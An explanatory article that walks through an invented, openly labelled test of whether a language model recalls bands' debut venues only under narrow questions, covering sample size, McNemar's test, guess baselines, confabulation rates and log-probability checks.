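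## A full test of a hidden-knowledge claim, worked with numbers

Suppose someone claims that a model has stored where hundreds of bands played their first gigs, but names the venue only when a user asks for it directly. The test below covers 300 bands, one fact each, and its results are invented.

### What to settle before asking anything

The testers choose the bands without looking at the model's answers. If they picked bands whose debut venue the model had just gotten wrong, the model would get some right on a second try with any prompt. They also check every venue against an outside source and drop bands whose debut is disputed.

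Asking for one fact per band is safer than asking for five facts about each of 60 bands, because answers about the same band tend to be right or wrong together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, where many questions share a passage.

The testers score a fact as right if more than half of its gradable answers are right, the rule Calderon and colleagues used. They also decide how to treat partly correct answers and refusals. For Gemma 3 27B in WikiProfile, a strict rule for ungradable answers excluded 21% of the facts, and a looser one excluded 3.5%. The share of facts counted as encoded was 80% under the strict rule and 76% under the looser one.

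**The number of facts.** The manual for Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a command in a statistics package, gives a formula for comparing two prompts on the same facts. Let d be the share of facts that only one of the two prompts gets right, and δ the difference between the prompts' scores. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the test needs about

n = [(1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²)) / δ]²

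facts. Suppose a pilot on other bands suggests that a helpful context will gain 13.3% of the facts and lose 5%. Then d is 0.183, δ is 0.083 and n is about 205. With 300 facts, the chance of detecting the difference rises to about 92%. If the difference were half as large and d stayed the same, the test would need more than 800 facts.

The testers list every comparison they will make and decide how to correct for guessing. They also run one prompt twice to measure how much the results differ when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind and sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as no difference.

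### The prompts

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Broad | Tell me about the early days of Oasis. |
| Narrow | Where did Oasis play their first show? |
| Narrow, with irrelevant context | Three sentences about lighthouses, then the narrow question |
| Narrow, with related context | Three sentences about how the band formed and who was in it, then the narrow question |
| Invented twin, broad and narrow | The broad and narrow questions, asked about the Tin Meridians |

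No prompt may contain the answer. A text search can catch "Boardwalk", but someone also has to check for nicknames, street addresses and other giveaways. The related context may contain cues, such as the band's home city. The irrelevant context is the same length, to control for the benefit of extra text. The twins show what the model does when it has nothing to recall.

Each condition gets eight answers per band, two from each of four paraphrases. Eight is a reasonable number. In Miller's worked example, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, taking eight answers instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by 58%. The maximum reduction, with unlimited answers, is 67%. Calderon and colleagues also chose eight, after finding that with eight answers, random variation changed the share of facts passed by only about half a percentage point either way.

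The temperature stays the same throughout. Miller advises against lowering it just to make results less noisy, because that can also change the score. In one of his examples, a model that averages 67% on true-or-false questions at a temperature of 1 would score 75% at a temperature of 0.

The testers mix the answers from all conditions before grading, so that a grader can't favour one condition. The grader reads each broad answer in full.

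### The results

The testers also ran the two prompts with added context on a model that could not know the facts. In this invented case, it was a second version of the same model, trained without any text about the gigs. Real testers would rarely have such a version, and would usually have to ask about similar events that happened after the model's training ended.

| Prompt | Right, out of 300 | Right, model that cannot know |
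|---|---|---|
| Broad | 90 | Not tested |
| Narrow | 165 | Not tested |
| Narrow, with irrelevant context | 170 | 45 |
| Narrow, with related context | 195 | 57 |

The totals hide some of the changes, because a new prompt can lose facts as well as gain them:

| Change of prompt | Gained | Lost | Net gain | McNemar's statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad to narrow | 81 | 6 | 75 | 64.7 | Below 0.0001 |
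| Narrow to narrow with irrelevant context | 22 | 17 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Irrelevant to related context | 40 | 15 | 25 | 11.4 | 0.0007 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the change of prompt had no real effect.

### The 75 facts gained by narrowing

The narrow question clearly produces more right answers than the broad one, but that doesn't show why. The broad prompt didn't include a request for a venue, so the total of 75 extra facts doesn't separate those the model could have given but left out from those it could retrieve only with the narrow question. Some may also be lucky guesses.

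The testers can separate out much of the effect of selection by asking the model for a longer account of each band's early days, without mentioning gigs. Suppose the longer accounts give the right venue for 132 bands. Then selection probably explains why 42 of the 75 facts were missing from the short accounts, and the other 33 remain unexplained.

Guessing could explain many of those. The model that cannot know the facts got 45 of 300 right with irrelevant context, a guess baseline of 15%. If every right answer comes from either recall or a guess, then

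share right = k + (1 − k) × g

where k is the share of facts recalled and g is the guess baseline. The narrow question scored 0.55, so with g at 0.15, k is 0.47. That makes about 141 facts recalled and 24 guessed. If the longer accounts contained no lucky guesses, only about nine of the original 75 facts would be left for access.

These estimates are rough, and the true number could easily be zero or 20. But a tester who compared only the broad and narrow scores might have reported 75 hidden facts.

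### The 25 facts gained from related context

Both prompts with added context contain the same narrow question, so selection can't explain the difference between them. Comparing them also controls for length, which makes it better than using the plain narrow question as the baseline. Adding irrelevant context to the plain question gained only five facts, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 7 to a gain of 17, so we can't rule out a real effect of length.

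#### McNemar's test

For each band, the model was either right or wrong with each kind of context:

| | Related context: right | Related context: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context: right | 155 | 15 |
| Irrelevant context: wrong | 40 | 90 |

The 245 facts in the "right both times" and "wrong both times" cells say nothing about which context works better. If the kind of context made no difference, the other 55 would split about evenly between gains and losses, like 55 tosses of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

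χ² = (gained − lost)² / (gained + lost) = (40 − 15)² / 55 = 11.4

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and one as high as 11.4 about seven times in 10,000, so the related context almost certainly had some effect. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the same test for a similar design, in which models attempt the same 164 programming problems under different prompts.

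The net gain is 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.6 to 13.1. If the testers had ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as coming from different sets of bands, the interval would have been 0.5 to 16.1. Pairing narrows the interval because some venues are hard to recall with either context, and comparing each band with itself removes that variation.

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a version of the test that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which would give 10.5 here. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend against this correction because it makes real effects harder to detect. Across 9,595 scenarios with no real effect, the uncorrected test's false positive rate sometimes exceeded the intended 5%, but never exceeded 5.4%.

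The choice matters more when few answers change. Fagerland and colleagues discuss a medical example in which seven children changed in one direction and one in the other. The uncorrected test gives a p-value of 0.034, and the standard exact test gives 0.070. For small samples, they suggest the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and gives 0.039.

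#### One result per fact

The model gave 2,400 answers in each condition, but the test uses 300 results, one per band. If the eight answers about each band always agreed, counting them separately would turn 40 gains and 15 losses into 320 and 120. The statistic would rise from 11.4 to 90.9, even though the test covered no more bands. For the same reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* estimates its uncertainty by resampling whole questions instead of single paraphrases.

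#### Several comparisons

Testing 20 useless contexts at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. Holm's correction controls this risk by ranking the p-values. With three comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05, and the procedure stops at the first failure. The result for related context passes, since 0.0007 is below 0.025. It would also have passed as the smallest p-value among 20 contexts, where the limit is 0.0025.

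The correction has to cover every comparison the testers made, including unreported ones. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied it to published MMLU scores for nine models, and three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant. One was the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, whose p-value rose from about 0.03 to 0.065 after correction for all 36 possible comparisons. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, so the tests couldn't be paired. Paired tests might have found more of the gaps significant.

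#### How much is guessing

McNemar's test shows that the related context helped, but it can't tell recall from better guessing. The model that cannot know the facts improved from 45 to 57, a gain of 12. It had nothing to recall, so all of this came from better guessing. Subtracting its gain from the tested model's leaves

25 − 12 = 13 facts

So 12 of the 25 may be guesses, though this is probably an overestimate if the two models guess equally well. The model without the facts could gain from better guessing on all 300, but the tested model could gain only on those it didn't already recall. The tested model scored 0.567 with irrelevant context, so by the earlier formula it recalled about 49% of the facts. Better guessing would then add about 0.51 × 12, or 6 facts, and the other 19 would come from better access to stored facts.

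The choice between these corrections affects the conclusion. Suppose the model that cannot have the stored knowledge gained 20 facts and lost 8, and that the two models' changes are unrelated.

| Correction | Facts left for access | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 11 to 39 |
| Subtract 6 | 19 | 4 to 34 |
| Subtract 12 | 13 | −5 to 31 |

After plain subtraction, the test no longer shows that the context helped the model recall anything. A tester who chose the correction after seeing these intervals could report either result, so the plan should specify the correction in advance. By Miller's sample-size formula, a test would need about 1,100 facts to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 13 in 300 after subtracting the guesses.

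The 300 facts support, at most, the claim that related context helps this model name the right venue and that improved recall is a plausible reason for roughly half to three-quarters of the gain.

### The 300 invented twins

The model named a venue for 30 of the 300 invented bands when given the broad prompt and for 180 when given the narrow question. All of these answers were confabulations, so narrowing the question raised the confabulation rate from 10% to 60%.

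The model can recall the venues of many real bands, so this doesn't mean that 60% of its answers about them are confabulated. But suppose it treats a real band whose venue it can't recall like an invented one. It failed to answer the narrow question correctly for 135 real bands, so it would give a wrong venue for about 81 of them and decline to answer for the rest.

| Prompt | Right venue | Wrong venue (estimated) | Wrong share of venues given |
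|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 90 | 21 | 19% |
| Narrow | 165 | 81 | 33% |

Someone who asked the narrow questions would get more right answers, but a third of the venues would be wrong, and they would need an outside source to tell which. The real share of wrong venues could be higher, since a familiar band name may make the model less likely to decline to answer.

### From result to explanation

More than one explanation can apply to the same set of answers, as in the worked case:

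| Result | Likely explanation | In the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| The fact appears when the user asks for a longer broad answer | Selection | 42 of the 75 facts gained by narrowing |
| Related context helps more than irrelevant context, and more than it helps a model that cannot know | Access | About 13 to 19 of the 25 facts, but possibly none |
| Scores differ as much between paraphrases of one prompt as between the two prompts | Wording | Needs the scores for each paraphrase |
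| A model that cannot know the facts improves too | Guessing | About 6 to 12 of the 25 facts |
| The model gives specific answers about things that don't exist | Confabulation | 180 of 300 twins with the narrow question |
| The model picks the right option less often than chance, or gives the fact once something removes a refusal | Withholding | Needs a multiple-choice test |

To check for withholding, the testers could take the 135 bands that the model missed with the narrow question and ask it to pick the right venue from four options for each. Random choices would be right for about 34 bands, and rarely for fewer than 24. A score below 24 would suggest withholding, unless the model was choosing wrong venues because they were more famous. A score well above 34 would suggest that the model can recognize venues it can't recall. A score close to 34 would suggest that it had stored few of these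 facts, at least in a form that these prompts can retrieve.

### What log-probabilities and activations would add

Counting right answers misses changes that are too small to alter the verdict. If related context raises the probability of "the Boardwalk" from 2% to 30%, the model will usually still fail to give it in more than half of eight answers. Some companies and all open models let testers see the probability of each token, usually as a logarithm. The testers can then compare the right answer with a plausible rival:

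| Context | The Boardwalk | The Haçienda | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 2% | 4% | 0.5 |
| Related, if it only narrows the list to Manchester clubs | 20% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Related, if it helps the model reach the fact | 30% | 10% | 3 |

In the second row, the right and wrong answers have both become ten times as likely, as they would if the model were only guessing better. The third row is better evidence of access, because the context has made the Boardwalk more likely relative to another well-known Manchester club. Running the same context with the names of other Manchester bands would still be a useful check, since its wording may favour the Boardwalk for all of them.

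Using token probabilities also removes sampling noise. Miller recommends them when the answer is a single token and the model answers without reasoning first. Venue names often span several tokens, so testers have to multiply the tokens' probabilities, then add the results for different ways of writing the same name. Calderon and colleagues sampled answers partly for this reason, and partly because token probabilities aren't available for most commercial models.

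The testers could also examine the model's activations for the 105 facts it still missed with related context. A probe trained on other bands might score four possible venues for each fact. Guessing would rank the right venue first about 26 times. If the probe did so 45 times, the activations would contain some information about the right answers. The testers would need to run the same kind of probe on the model that cannot know these facts, and on the text of the options alone. If either also reached 45, the probe could be using clues in the names.

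### With only a chat window

A user with one question and an ordinary chat product can run a smaller version in about half an hour:

1. Find the right answer in a reliable source, and write down what will count as correct.
2. Turn off web search and memory, and note which model is answering. Start a new chat for each attempt, because the model can read everything earlier in the same one.
3. Ask the broad question in five new chats, using at least two wordings. After recording each answer, reply "What else?" and record what that adds.
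4. Ask the narrow question in five new chats, again in at least two wordings. Leave out the answer and anything that hints at it.
5. Ask the narrow question about an invented subject with a similar name, also in five new chats.
6. Check every answer against the source, including the extra details.

If "the Boardwalk" turns up after "What else?", the short answer probably just left it out. If it appears in all five narrow answers and only one of the first broad answers, luck is unlikely to be the reason, since a split that favourable would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, but the cause could still be selection. If the model also says "the Boardwalk" for an invented Manchester band, it may have guessed. If it names five different venues in five chats, that suggests confabulation.

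One fact can't show how often a model does any of this. To estimate that, the user could choose 20 facts in advance and count how many the model gets right only with the narrow question and how many only with the broad one. Counts of eight and one would be fairly good evidence of a real difference (mid-p value 0.02), but counts of five and two would not (0.29).
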